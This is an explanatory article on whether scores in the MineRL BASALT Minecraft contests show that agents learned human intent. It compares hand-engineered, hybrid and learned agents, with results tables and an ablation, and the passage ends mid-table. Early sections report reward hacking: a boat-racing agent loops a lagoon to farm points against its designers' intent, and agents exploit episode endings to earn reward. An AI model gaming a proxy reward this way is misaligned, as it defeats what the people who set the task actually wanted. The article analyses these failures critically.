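# Hand-engineering versus general learning in benchmarks that test whether AI follows human intent

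## What does it mean to test whether an agent follows intent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Most agent benchmarks have an exact goal, such as winning a game of chess, and the score measures how well an agent reaches it. Some researchers have built benchmarks that instead test whether an agent can find out what a person wants done and do it. The person's intent covers everything they want from the task, including anything the written description leaves out.

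Scores on these benchmarks are easy to misread because a hand-engineered agent may score well without having learned anything. Hand-engineering means that a developer writes their own understanding of the task into the agent as code, rules, features or fixed sequences of actions. General learning means that the agent acquires behaviour from data or feedback, by a method that would work unchanged on other tasks.

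### Telling an agent what to do

Suppose someone wants a robot to clear the table after dinner. The traditional approach is to write a reward function, a formula that scores how well the agent is doing, and then apply reinforcement learning, which trains the agent by trial and error to collect more reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is unclear how to compute a suitable reward from a robot's sensors. If a developer awards a point for every object that leaves the table, a robot can get full marks by sweeping the plates onto the floor. The developer can subtract points for broken plates, and then for throwing away food that someone meant to keep, but there is no obvious end to the list of things a human helper would know without being told.

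The person could instead clear the table many times while the robot records what they do. The simplest way to use these recordings, called demonstrations, is behavioural cloning, which trains the agent to predict the action the demonstrator took in each situation. Nobody has to write a formula, but the method works badly for actions that are rare but decisive. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed a contest in the video game Minecraft that included making a waterfall. The agent they cloned from demonstrations learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one. They think this is probably because pouring the water takes up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions.

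Comparisons ask less of the person, who only has to recognise good behaviour. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to assign a reward $\hat{r}$ to each observation $o$ and action $a$ in such a way that its totals predict the person's choices:

$$\hat{P}[\text{clip 1 preferred}] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

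If the model gives the first clip a total reward of 2 and the second a total of 1, it predicts that the person will prefer the first about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent on the predicted reward, the improved agent produces new clips, and the person judges those too. The method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks with 700 comparisons. It took 900 comparisons and under an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward function by hand.

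Shah and colleagues call all such techniques "learning from human feedback". They use "feedback" more broadly than usual, to mean any information about what the designer wants, so it includes demonstrations as well as corrections.

### Why the test cannot supply a reward function

The standard warning about reward functions comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and doesn't directly reward progress around it. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire,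 hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) later used the case to illustrate reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for progress towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless each extra reward reflects the change in some fixed measure of how promising the agent's situation is. Under that rule, an agent that loops back to its starting point makes no lasting gain, because it loses the extra reward it collected along the way. When targets reappear, however, the agent can collect the reward for them again on every lap.

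Shah and colleagues attribute Clark and Amodei's problem to how reinforcement learning uses reward functions, not just to their choice of formula. Reinforcement learning treats the reward function as the definitive statement of correct behaviour in every possible situation, even though the person who wrote it had only some situations in mind. Shah and colleagues would instead treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, which may be incomplete or wrong, and add other kinds of evidence to it.

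If a benchmark's designers provide a reward function that captures the intent, they have done the hard part themselves, and the benchmark only tests how well an agent maximises a number. Withholding the function and using it only for scoring does not help much. Shah, the lead organiser of the BASALT contest, argued in a 2021 newsletter that developers could turn any automated evaluation into a reward function. BASALT therefore relied on human judges, who watched videos of two agents and chose the one that had done the task better.

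### When the environment gives the goal away

Before BASALT, researchers usually tested learning from human feedback on tasks that had a reward function. They hid this function from the agent during training, then used it to score the result. This is a valid test only if the agent could not have earned the hidden reward without the feedback, and in 2018 two research groups showed that it often could.

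A high Atari score is poor evidence that an agent has learned its goal from a person, because an agent can score points through curiosity alone. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari video games without the game score. Each agent tried to predict what would follow from its actions, and its only reward was its prediction error, which drew it towards unfamiliar situations. The agents still collected more game points than random play in 70% or 75% of the games, depending on how they encoded the screen. Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, shows why. Every brick that disappears leaves a more complicated and less predictable pattern, while losing the last life brings back the opening layout, which the agent already knows well. Curiosity therefore favours hitting bricks and staying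 alive. Random play is a low bar, though, and the curious agents did worse than that in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

The other example is Hopper, a standard task in which a simulated one-legged robot has to travel forward without falling over. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied an imitation method in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. The agent's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action came from the expert. As a check, they left the discriminator untrained and fixed $D$ at 0.5, so the agent received a constant reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 per step, whatever the robot did. The agent reached around 1,000 points, about a third of expert level, without using any demonstrations. An attempt ends when the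 robot falls, so the agent could collect more reward by keeping it upright for longer.

The constant reward also beat behavioural cloning, but the test conditions favoured the constant reward. Following earlier work, Kostrikov and colleagues kept only one step in twenty from their demonstrations to make imitation harder, and they note that cloning does well with complete demonstrations.

In both cases, much of the information comes from how an attempt ends. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can get a high score in Breakout when its only reward is one point for each step it stays alive, so they removed the end-of-game signal from their agents' training. Christiano and colleagues had taken a similar precaution a year earlier by replacing early endings in their robot tasks with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. These changes remove one source of information but leave the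 environment as it was, and a game like Pong offers hardly anything to do except return the ball.

These older results come from small networks that researchers trained from scratch on one task at a time, so they are weak evidence of how present-day systems behave. But they do explain why the BASALT organisers, who cited both 2018 studies, moved to Minecraft. Minecraft players build houses, keep animals, explore caves or do nothing in particular, so the game gives an agent few clues about which of these a person wants.

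### A scale of domain knowledge

An open world makes it harder for an agent to pick up the goal from its surroundings, but a developer can still write the goal into the agent. How much the developer contributes varies, and Minecraft agents have covered the whole range. Several examples come from MineRL Diamond, a sister contest to BASALT in which agents had to obtain a diamond and earned points for each material and tool along the way.

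At the general end, a developer supplies little more than a training method. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer, a reinforcement learning algorithm that ran with the same settings on more than 150 tasks and was the first to collect Minecraft diamonds from scratch. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a successor that obtained diamonds after training only on recorded play, without practicing in the game. But a method can be general without learning intent. Dreamer's developers, for example, still had to express the goal as a reward.

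In an intermediate approach, the developer uses a general learning algorithm but decides what it sees and what it can do. In the MineRL Diamond track that allowed any technique, the team WinOrGoHome replaced the game's controls with 20 actions of its own design and used its knowledge of Minecraft to block some of them when they would be pointless. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team also gave the agent running counts of the items it had collected and wrote a more detailed reward function. The agent then trained with reinforcement learning over hundreds of millions of frames.

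Hybrid agents, which combine learned parts with hand-engineered ones, come further along. In the same track, the team X3 hand-coded the behaviour for every stage of the task except chopping down trees, which its agent learned by imitation. The split depends on how hard each stage is to program. Kanervisto and colleagues explain that a single if-then statement can handle crafting a tool once the materials are there, whereas finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to write as rules.

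A fully hand-engineered agent learns nothing. The contest organisers gave newcomers one as a starting point, and it carried out a sequence of actions that the organisers had fixed in advance.

The scale measures how much knowledge of the task people put in, which no longer always matches whether the finished agent is a script. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four general-purpose coding agents received a one-paragraph objective and a standard software library for controlling a Minecraft character. The agents, rather than people, wrote the programs that played the game, and they finished it in a little over 27 hours. The library, which came with a ready-made pathfinding plugin, counts as human knowledge of Minecraft, so this case belongs somewhere in the middle of the scale.

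### From "scored well" to "learned what people wanted"

Suppose judges compare videos of several robots and prefer one. Researchers would like to conclude that this robot learned what people wanted. That conclusion assumes that the robot's behaviour came from what people showed or told it in training. Researchers usually also assume that the same training would have worked if people had wanted something else, such as a table laid for breakfast.

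Suppose the developer of the winning robot wrote a short program that finds the nearest plate, carries it to the sink, and repeats until no plates are left. The judges see a clear table and are right to prefer this robot. But the developer, not the robot, worked out from the task description that plates belong in the sink. If the robot were shown a hundred demonstrations of someone laying a table, it would still carry plates to the sink, because no part of it learns from demonstrations. The score accurately measures how well the robot clears tables, but it is not evidence that the robot can learn intent.

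Scores for hybrid agents are harder to interpret. The robot might recognise plates using a network trained on thousands of hand-labelled photographs. The network does learn from human labels, but it learns only what plates look like. The developer still decides what the robot should do with a plate, and a single score for the whole robot does not separate what the network learned from what the developer built in.

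In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, a retrospective on the second BASALT contest, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) wrote that competitors can usually find a way to place high without meaningfully following the purpose of the contest. The organisers had nonetheless allowed hand-engineering from the start. When a commenter on the launch post, *BASALT*, found the benchmark less interesting for that reason, the reply was that people who build real systems also know the task in advance. That is a fair answer for someone who just wants a clear table, but it doesn't establish that a high score shows an agent can follow intent. That is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure.

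### Who takes the shortcut

A shortcut is a way to score well on a benchmark without the ability it was designed to measure. The circling boat and the plate-carrying program both take shortcuts, but these arise in different ways. Nobody at OpenAI planned for the boat to circle the lagoon. It learned to do so in training because circling raised its score, and the result plainly went against what the developers wanted. The plate-carrying program's shortcut is deliberate, and the program behaves just as the person at the table hoped.

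Anyone who watches a video of the boat can see that something has gone wrong, so human judges are a reasonable defence against shortcuts that an agent finds in training. But they will miss a developer's shortcut, because the behaviour in the video is good. To find that kind of shortcut, an investigator has to read the code, remove the hand-written parts and see what still works, or give the agent a task that its developer did not know about.

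Some cases fall between the two. No one programmed the Hopper robot to stay upright, but someone chose a reward that could never be negative, and Kostrikov and colleagues remark that such a choice may already encode strong prior knowledge about the task. Tuning is a less obvious case. A researcher who hides the reward function from the agent may still look at it while adjusting the training settings over repeated runs, and so pass information about the goal to the agent. Shah suspected that this practice had inflated published results for learning from human feedback, and saw it as an advantage of BASALT that the contest had no true reward function to tune against.

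## What won the contest that asked agents to learn from people?

The BASALT contest ran at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021 and 2022. Hybrid agents won both times. Their developers wrote out the steps of each task by hand and used learning for the parts they could not easily program, such as recognising a cave. In 2021 an agent trained only on demonstrations finished just behind the winner, but in 2022 no such agent came close.

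### Four tasks without a reward function

For each task the organisers wrote a short description and set up a Minecraft world to attempt it in:

- FindCave: the agent starts on a plain and has to find a natural cave. In 2022 it had three minutes and was not allowed to dig down to one.
- MakeWaterfall: the agent starts in the mountains with a supply of water. It has to build a beautiful waterfall and then move to a spot from which to take a scenic picture of it.
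- CreateVillageAnimalPen: the agent starts in a village with fences and animal food. It has to build a pen next to a house and get two animals of the same kind inside, without harming the village.
- BuildVillageHouse: the agent has to add a house in the style of the village, in an appropriate place, again without doing harm.

Minecraft has no camera, so in 2021 an agent took a picture by throwing a snowball. In 2022 it did so by pressing the Escape key, which also ended the attempt.

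Parts of these descriptions have no obvious formula. A program with access to the game's data could check whether water is flowing, but someone would still have to define what counts as a beautiful waterfall or an appropriate place for a house. The organisers also supplied recordings of people attempting each task, but teams did not have to use them.

### One banned technique

In their proposal for the 2021 contest, Shah and colleagues called the rules "no-holds-barred". Teams could use any technique, including code written for a single task, because nobody restricts how developers build AI systems in the real world. The one exception was extracting data from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the contest's interface gave them.

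This ban applied to training as well as to the finished agent. A developer could not, for instance, read from the game's internal data whether the agent was in a village and reward it for being there, even if the finished agent worked from images alone. Shah and colleagues justified the ban by noting that developers of real-world systems usually have no perfect simulator to consult.

The contest also limited training for all four tasks to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback, which kept it affordable and made cheating easier to detect. The organisers read the code of the leading entries, retrained the agents, and checked that the new versions behaved like the submitted ones. In 2021 they found no reason to disqualify anyone.

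The organisers tried to discourage task-specific code indirectly, by requiring every team to submit an agent for each of the four tasks and counting all four towards the final score. Shah and colleagues hoped this would encourage general-purpose techniques, although they did not require teams to use the same training code for every task.

### From matches to scores

Each comparison between two agents counted as a match. The judges had the same task descriptions as the teams, and both videos in a match came from the same randomly generated world. The organisers fed the results into TrueSkill, a rating system that represents each agent's skill as a bell curve. The curve's mean is the best estimate of the agent's skill, and its width shows the uncertainty. Each win, loss or draw updates both agents' curves.

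To combine the four tasks, the organisers rescaled the ratings within each one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here $x$ is the agent's estimated skill, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these estimates across the entries. A score of zero is average for the task. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that they never divided by less than 1 because tiny differences would otherwise look large on a task where all the agents behaved alike. They also warn that scores can't be compared across years because they depend on which agents took part.

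### A prediction about heuristics

In a comment under the 2021 launch post, one of the organisers explained why they had allowed hand-written reward functions and heuristics (hand-coded rules of thumb). The organisers did not expect either to work well unless a team spent a great deal of time on it. They had considered how they would solve the candidate tasks by hand, and had dropped a couple as a result.

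The organiser was less sure about heuristics than about reward functions, and conceded that the tasks might be simple enough for heuristics to solve. The organiser still predicted that heuristics would not be enough, or that designing good enough ones would take longer than building a system that learned from demonstrations.

A commenter was doubtful, and could imagine solving one task, MakeWaterfall, without any machine learning, though only with a massive amount of work. The commenter also asked whether a developer could have the game engine generate many pictures of trees, train a network to recognise them, and build that network into a hand-coded agent. The organiser replied that this would break the rules. A developer could instead train such a network on images that people had labelled by hand, as the 2021 winner did.

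### The 2021 results

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021. The baseline in the table is the behavioural-cloning agent that the organisers gave teams as a starting point.

| Team | Average | FindCave | Waterfall | AnimalPen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | -0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | -0.06 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
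| mina | 0.05 | 0.80 | -0.71 | -0.08 | 0.18 |
| yamato.kataoka | -0.10 | -0.17 | 0.00 | -0.24 | 0.00 |
| Reforcos_de_Minecraft | -0.17 | -0.60 | 0.18 | -0.25 | -0.03 |
| UEF | -0.19 | -0.19 | -0.49 | -0.03 | -0.05 |
| Baseline | -0.21 | -0.26 | -0.43 | -0.04 | -0.12 |
| chrischongtt | -0.30 | -0.60 | -0.32 | -0.20 | -0.06 |
| Granite | -0.41 | 0.10 | -0.61 | -1.12 | 0.00 |
| PA-P | -0.49 | -0.36 | -0.76 | -0.79 | -0.05 |

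The top three finished well ahead of the rest, but so close together that another round of judging might have changed their order, according to Shah and colleagues. Without the MakeWaterfall task, KAIROS would have come fourth, behind mina, instead of first.

### How KAIROS built its agent

The KAIROS team turned to hand-engineering because learning alone had not worked. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues report in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2022) that they had 40 to 80 demonstrations per task, some of which did not complete the task, and that behavioural cloning on these gave poor results. They also tried adversarial imitation, which trains a discriminator network like the one in the Hopper experiment, but could not make it work within the computing limit. They then split each task into stages and chose either learning or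 code for each one.

The team began with a network that recognises what the agent is looking at. They drew up a list of thirteen labels useful for the four tasks, such as "inside a cave", "at the top of a mountain" and "open space", with one for frames that showed nothing relevant. People then labelled 81,888 frames from the demonstrations. More than half showed nothing relevant, and only 1.29% showed the inside of a cave, so the team made the rarer labels come up more often in training. The classifier took in a 64-by-64-pixel image and estimated which labels applied.

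The agent also needed to know where it was, for example to return to animals it had passed earlier. The ban on simulator data meant that the team could not read its coordinates from the game, so they estimated them from its actions. According to a Minecraft wiki, a player walks at about 4.317 metres per second. The simulator runs at 20 frames per second, which gives 0.216 metres per frame. The team updated the estimated position at every frame in which the agent moved forward:

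$$x_{t+1} = x_t + d\cos\theta, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + d\sin\theta$$

The heading $\theta$ is the sum of all the agent's turns, and the distance $d$ is 0.216 metres for walking, 0.281 for sprinting and 0.356 for sprinting and jumping. The agent could then mark animals, water and open ground on a map as the classifier detected them. The method assumes flat ground, and the estimated position keeps changing even when the agent is stuck behind an obstacle.

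The agent moved around using a second network, which the team trained by imitation separately for each task. The team removed every action except movement from the demonstrations, so this network learned how people travel when looking for a cave or a building site, but not what they do when they get there.

The developers supplied the rest through a state machine, which is hand-written control code that switches between fixed behaviours when set conditions are met. For MakeWaterfall it ran through five stages:

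1. Let the navigation network walk around the mountains.
2. When the classifier reports that the agent is at the top of a mountain, place extra blocks to make the waterfall higher.
3. Look down, take out the bucket and pour the water.
4. Walk forward, away from the waterfall.
5. Turn round and throw the snowball to take the picture.

In an interview with Columbia Engineering, the team said that the agent walks a fixed distance before it takes the picture, and that this stage was particularly hard to make look human. They evidently succeeded, because judges who compared the entries for human-like behaviour also ranked KAIROS first.

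FindCave needed only two stages. The agent walked until the classifier detected a cave, then threw the snowball. For the pen and the house, the agent looked for open ground and then replayed the actions a human demonstrator had used to build one. In the pen task, it then used its map to walk to the nearest animal it had seen, held out food, and led the animal back.

In the building stage, the agent copied a recording of a human and did not learn how to build. The task required the new house to match its neighbours, but none of the thirteen labels describes a village's style, so the state machine had no information about which style to use. KAIROS scored -0.06 on BuildVillageHouse, about average for a task on which no team made much progress.

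### Close rivals that relied on imitation

The second-placed team, obsidian, used one learning method for all four tasks and added no labels of its own. The method, Inverse Q-Learning, uses demonstrations to learn a function that estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to. The algorithm is given no reward, so it searches for a function under which the demonstrators' behaviour makes sense. This function implies both a way of acting and a reward for each step. Unlike behavioural cloning, the method also takes into account where an action leads. During training, the agent practised in the game and learned from that experience as well as from the demonstrations.

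Obsidian also gave its agent a memory, using a recurrent network that carries information from one frame to the next. Shah and colleagues credit the memory with behaviours that the team's agents learned less well without it. In MakeWaterfall, for example, the agent learned to stay near the waterfall it had just made and end the attempt there, which often determined whether it succeeded. KAIROS had programmed that stage by hand.

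The team still made some choices for each task, including which game items the agent could use, how long it trained and how large its network was. They also deleted the frames in which demonstrators did nothing, and did not let the agent end an attempt unless it was confident enough. These adjustments build in far less knowledge of the task than a list of stages does. Obsidian had the highest score on FindCave and the second highest on the animal pen.

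NotYourRL, which came third, had the plan closest to what the organisers had in mind. The team wanted to train an agent on demonstrations, learn a reward model from comparisons between clips, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and then improve the agent with reinforcement learning. It ran short of time and replaced the human judges with an automatic rule. The rule always ranked human clips above the agent's, and the agent's above clips of random behaviour. It also ranked later clips above earlier ones, because the team assumed that most of the reward comes near the end of an attempt.

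The reward model learned to predict these comparisons with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training the agent with it produced no visible improvement. Shah and colleagues suggest that the clips may have been easy to tell apart without conveying much about the task. A network can learn to distinguish a human player from random button-pressing without learning what the player is trying to build. NotYourRL left out the reward model and entered the agent it had trained by imitation. That agent had the best score on the animal pen.

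None of the top teams used live human feedback, although the rules allowed ten hours of it. They learned from people only through recorded demonstrations and, in KAIROS's case, labels on images.

### The 2022 results

For the second contest, the organisers kept the four tasks but gave teams a much better starting point. OpenAI contributed Video PreTraining (VPT), a model that had learned to play Minecraft from online videos, and more than 600 hours of demonstrations of the tasks. The new baseline was VPT trained further on these demonstrations by behavioural cloning. Milani and colleagues had hoped that teams would train the model further using human feedback, but they again allowed any method.

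Sixty-three teams took part. Two expert humans also played the tasks in the same test worlds, and the organisers added an agent that acted at random. Sixty-five crowd workers provided 3,049 usable judgements.

| Entry | Average | FindCave | Waterfall | AnimalPen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
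| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | -0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | -0.20 | -0.18 |
| JustATry | -0.15 | -0.31 | -0.02 | -0.15 | -0.14 |
| TheRealMiners | -0.16 | 0.07 | -0.03 | -0.28 | -0.38 |
| yamato.kataoka | -0.25 | -0.33 | -0.20 | -0.27 | -0.18 |
| corianas | -0.25 | -0.05 | -0.26 | -0.45 | -0.24 |
| Li_and_Ivan | -0.31 | -0.15 | -0.72 | -0.14 | -0.22 |
| Baseline | -0.32 | -0.43 | -0.23 | -0.19 | -0.42 |
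| KAIROS | -0.36 | -0.35 | -0.32 | -0.41 | -0.36 |
| Miner007 | -0.37 | -0.07 | -0.76 | -0.12 | -0.52 |
| KABasalt | -0.38 | -0.57 | -0.23 | -0.41 | -0.31 |
| Random | -1.35 | -1.80 | -1.29 | -1.14 | -1.16 |

Milani and colleagues also give GoUp a total of 2.09 in their text, but its four task scores add up to 2.91, which fits the average of 0.73 in the table.

### How GoUp built its agent

GoUp's developers noticed that in all four tasks, the agent walks around, looks for a target, and does something when it finds it. They used learning for the walking and looking, and wrote code for most of what came after.

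They fine-tuned VPT on the FindCave demonstrations to handle walking, and trained several image-recognition networks to handle looking, using frames they had labelled by hand. These included 10,000 images for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground and 1,750 for mountain tops. As in the 2021 KAIROS agent, a state machine switched control between the parts.

Some of the code corrected the networks' mistakes. When the flat-ground network found a building site, a script made the agent perform a few actions and compared the images before and after to check that the ground was flat. If it wasn't, the agent dug or placed blocks to level it, and moved on if that failed.

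To build a house, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and door. It used the game image to work out which stage it had reached. It also used the Hough transform, a standard image-processing technique, to find straight lines in the image and correct the direction it was facing. GoUp scored 1.11 on BuildVillageHouse, while no other team scored above 0.04.

The teams that ranked below GoUp relied more on demonstrations. UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the situation most like its own and copied what the human had done next. It searched again when the two situations had drifted too far apart, or after 128 steps at the latest. This simple method had the best score on FindCave. Voggite improved on behavioural cloning by giving more weight to rare actions, but it also used some hand-written rules. Under one of them, pouring out the water was the agent's signal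 to climb down and take the picture.

### KAIROS changes its method

KAIROS returned in 2022 with a very different agent, which added human preferences to Inverse Q-Learning, the method obsidian had used the year before. As the agent practised, people compared videos of its attempts, and a reward model built on VPT learned from their choices. The team trained the agent both to imitate the demonstrations and to earn a high predicted reward, and penalised it for straying too far from the demonstrations or changing too much between updates.

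This design used learning from human feedback much as the organisers had intended, and it won one of their research prizes. But it scored -0.36, against -0.32 for the baseline. That difference is too small to show that the agent was worse, but there is no sign that its added components helped. KABasalt, which also set out to learn a reward model from preferences, scored -0.38 after devoting much of its effort to making VPT work with existing software.

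The KAIROS team won with hand-engineering in its first entry and fell to the baseline with learning in its second. The opponents and the starting model also changed between the two entries, and the team had to get a new algorithm working within a single contest, so the difference in results can't be attributed to learning alone. The second result shows that preference learning was hard to get working in Minecraft in 2022, but it doesn't show how well it could have worked with more time.

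### How far the prediction held

The prediction held if it meant that heuristics would not solve the tasks. GoUp scored 1.44 points below the weaker of the two humans, a wider gap than the 1.05 points between GoUp and the baseline. The 2021 table had no human scores, but Shah and colleagues judged that the best agents succeeded far less often than people do even on FindCave, which they had meant to be the easiest task. The agents that relied on learning did not solve the tasks either, so the heuristics' failure is not evidence that learning was the better approach.

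The prediction was less accurate about how the two approaches would compare. The 2021 results were close enough to support either side, but in 2022 GoUp's lead over UniTeam was larger than UniTeam's lead over the baseline. The KAIROS team, at least, did not find it faster to build a system that learned from demonstrations, since they had tried that first and failed. The best counterexample is Obsidian, which nearly won in 2021 with one method and little knowledge of the individual tasks.

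MakeWaterfall was a good example for the commenter to choose. KAIROS won the 2021 contest because of its result on that task, and in 2022 it was the task on which GoUp came closest to the humans. GoUp was 0.73 points behind the weaker human on the waterfall, 1.17 on the house, 1.63 on the cave and 2.18 on the animal pen. One likely reason is that a developer can script in advance most of what the agent does after it finds a good place for a waterfall or a house, but can't script where animals will wander or where the next cave will be.

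The four tasks discouraged hand-engineering less than the organisers had hoped. KAIROS chose labels that it could share between tasks, and GoUp used the same overall pattern for all four, so each team could reuse some of its engineering work.

Goecks and colleagues were open about their approach and put "knowledge engineering" in the title of their paper. The phrase was also in the title of the talk that AIcrowd (2021), the contest's host, had scheduled for the team on the day the organisers announced the winners. The organiser in the launch thread had expected that, once researchers used BASALT as a benchmark outside the contest, few would write a paper about solving it with special-case heuristics, because such a paper would be embarrassing.

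Both winners used networks that had learned from human labels and demonstrations, so neither contest tested heuristics alone. But when Goecks and colleagues replaced the learned navigation in their 2021 agent with hand-written random exploration, judges rated it only slightly lower on average.

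## How much of the winning agents' performance was learned?

The best evidence comes from the KAIROS team, which compared its 2021 winner with a version that lacked the navigation learned from demonstrations. That version kept most of the winner's advantage over behavioural cloning. But it still used the other learned part, the image classifier, so the results don't show what the hand-written code could achieve without any learning.

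### The KAIROS comparison

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much difference it makes. Goecks and colleagues compared four types of player:

- Behavioural cloning: an agent that learned only from the contest's demonstrations.
- Engineered: the KAIROS agent with random movements and camera turns in place of its learned navigation.
- Hybrid: the full KAIROS agent.
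- Human: recordings of people, taken from the contest's demonstrations.

The team used ten videos of each type on each task, or 160 in all. Seven judges filled in 268 forms, each comparing two videos. The judges chose which player did the task better, which was faster and which looked more human, and could answer "None" to any question. The team turned the answers into TrueSkill ratings and averaged the ratings over the four tasks.

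| Player | Best | Fastest | Most human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20.30 ± 1.81 | 19.42 ± 1.94 | 20.09 ± 2.04 |
| Engineered | 24.21 ± 1.46 | 26.92 ± 1.45 | 26.02 ± 1.56 |
| Hybrid | 25.49 ± 1.40 | 27.59 ± 1.38 | 26.94 ± 1.57 |
| Human | 32.56 ± 1.85 | 28.36 ± 1.69 | 36.41 ± 2.12 |

Ratings are easier to interpret as chances of winning. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, give TrueSkill's formula, which simplifies to this if draws are left out:

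$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is a player's rating, $\sigma$ is the error in that rating, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\beta$ is how much a player's performance varies between attempts. With TrueSkill's usual default of about 4.17 for $\beta$, the hybrid would beat the engineered agent about 58% of the time and the cloned agent about 79%. The human would beat the hybrid about 87% of the time.

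The experiment was too small to confirm that learned navigation helped, but it was probably large enough to show that the hybrid was better than cloning. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) estimates that researchers need about $2.63/\delta^2$ judgments, not counting draws, for a 90% chance of detecting a preference that differs from an even split by $\delta$, or about 400 judgments for a 58% preference and 30 for a 79% preference. The KAIROS team had about 45 forms for each pair of player types, including those on which the judge answered "None".

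The errors in the table support the same conclusion. Each is the average of an agent's errors on the four tasks, which overstates the uncertainty of its average rating. But even if the tasks' errors are independent, the hybrid's lead of 1.28 over the engineered agent has an error of about 1.0.

### What the comparison isolates

Goecks and colleagues describe the engineered agent as almost identical to the hybrid, with only the navigation replaced, although they sometimes call it a purely engineered solution. By that description, the agent kept the classifier, which had learned from human labels. The hand-written code used the classifier to recognise a cave, a mountain top or a building site.

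The lead of 1.28 therefore measures how much better learned navigation did than random movement. It would probably have been smaller if the comparison had been with a sensible hand-written search.

The engineered agent's lead of 3.91 over the cloned agent is harder to interpret because the two differ in several ways. The engineered agent has the classifier, the position estimate, the state machine and the scripts, but nothing the cloned agent learned from demonstrations. Some of its lead must come from the human labels, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

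Cloning was also a weak baseline for learning. In the contest, obsidian trained on the same demonstrations with a better imitation method and finished just behind KAIROS. The experiment shows that the hybrid beat simple imitation, but it doesn't show whether the hybrid beat the best learning method available.

### Results by task

The averages hide large differences between the tasks. These are the ratings for the best performance:

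| Player | FindCave | Waterfall | AnimalPen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24.32 ± 1.27 | 15.16 ± 2.10 | 21.87 ± 1.94 | 19.83 ± 1.92 |
| Engineered | 24.29 ± 1.21 | 23.16 ± 1.60 | 23.56 ± 1.38 | 25.81 ± 1.66 |
| Hybrid | 25.14 ± 1.19 | 26.53 ± 1.39 | 26.49 ± 1.48 | 23.81 ± 1.55 |
| Human | 32.90 ± 1.52 | 24.39 ± 1.62 | 33.89 ± 1.73 | 39.05 ± 2.53 |

On FindCave, the engineered agent rated slightly lower than cloning for both performance and speed, although Goecks and colleagues write that their two agents beat cloning on every measure. Engineering could add little, since the only scripted step was to throw a snowball once the classifier detected a cave.

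Engineering made the biggest difference on MakeWaterfall, where a script can pour the water every time but cloned agents seldom do. Learned navigation seems to have helped too, perhaps by taking the agent to better places.

The hybrid rated higher than the humans on this task, and judges preferred it in 70% of direct comparisons. But the humans were not expert players, and Goecks and colleagues note that the people in the recordings were not always able or willing to do the task as described. In the 2022 contest, where two experts played, no agent came close to them on any task.

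On BuildVillageHouse, the engineered agent beat the hybrid on all three questions. Both agents built the house by replaying a human's recorded actions, so they differed only in how they moved. The engineered agent's random movement may have been good enough to find open ground, or the result may be chance. The gap of 2.0 is smaller than its error of about 2.3, and the gap between these two agents is less than twice its error on every task.

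### How one task decided the 2021 contest

Of the four tasks, only MakeWaterfall was essential to KAIROS's win. This table shows how the four highest-placed teams' average scores would have changed if the organisers had left out one task:

| Task left out | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
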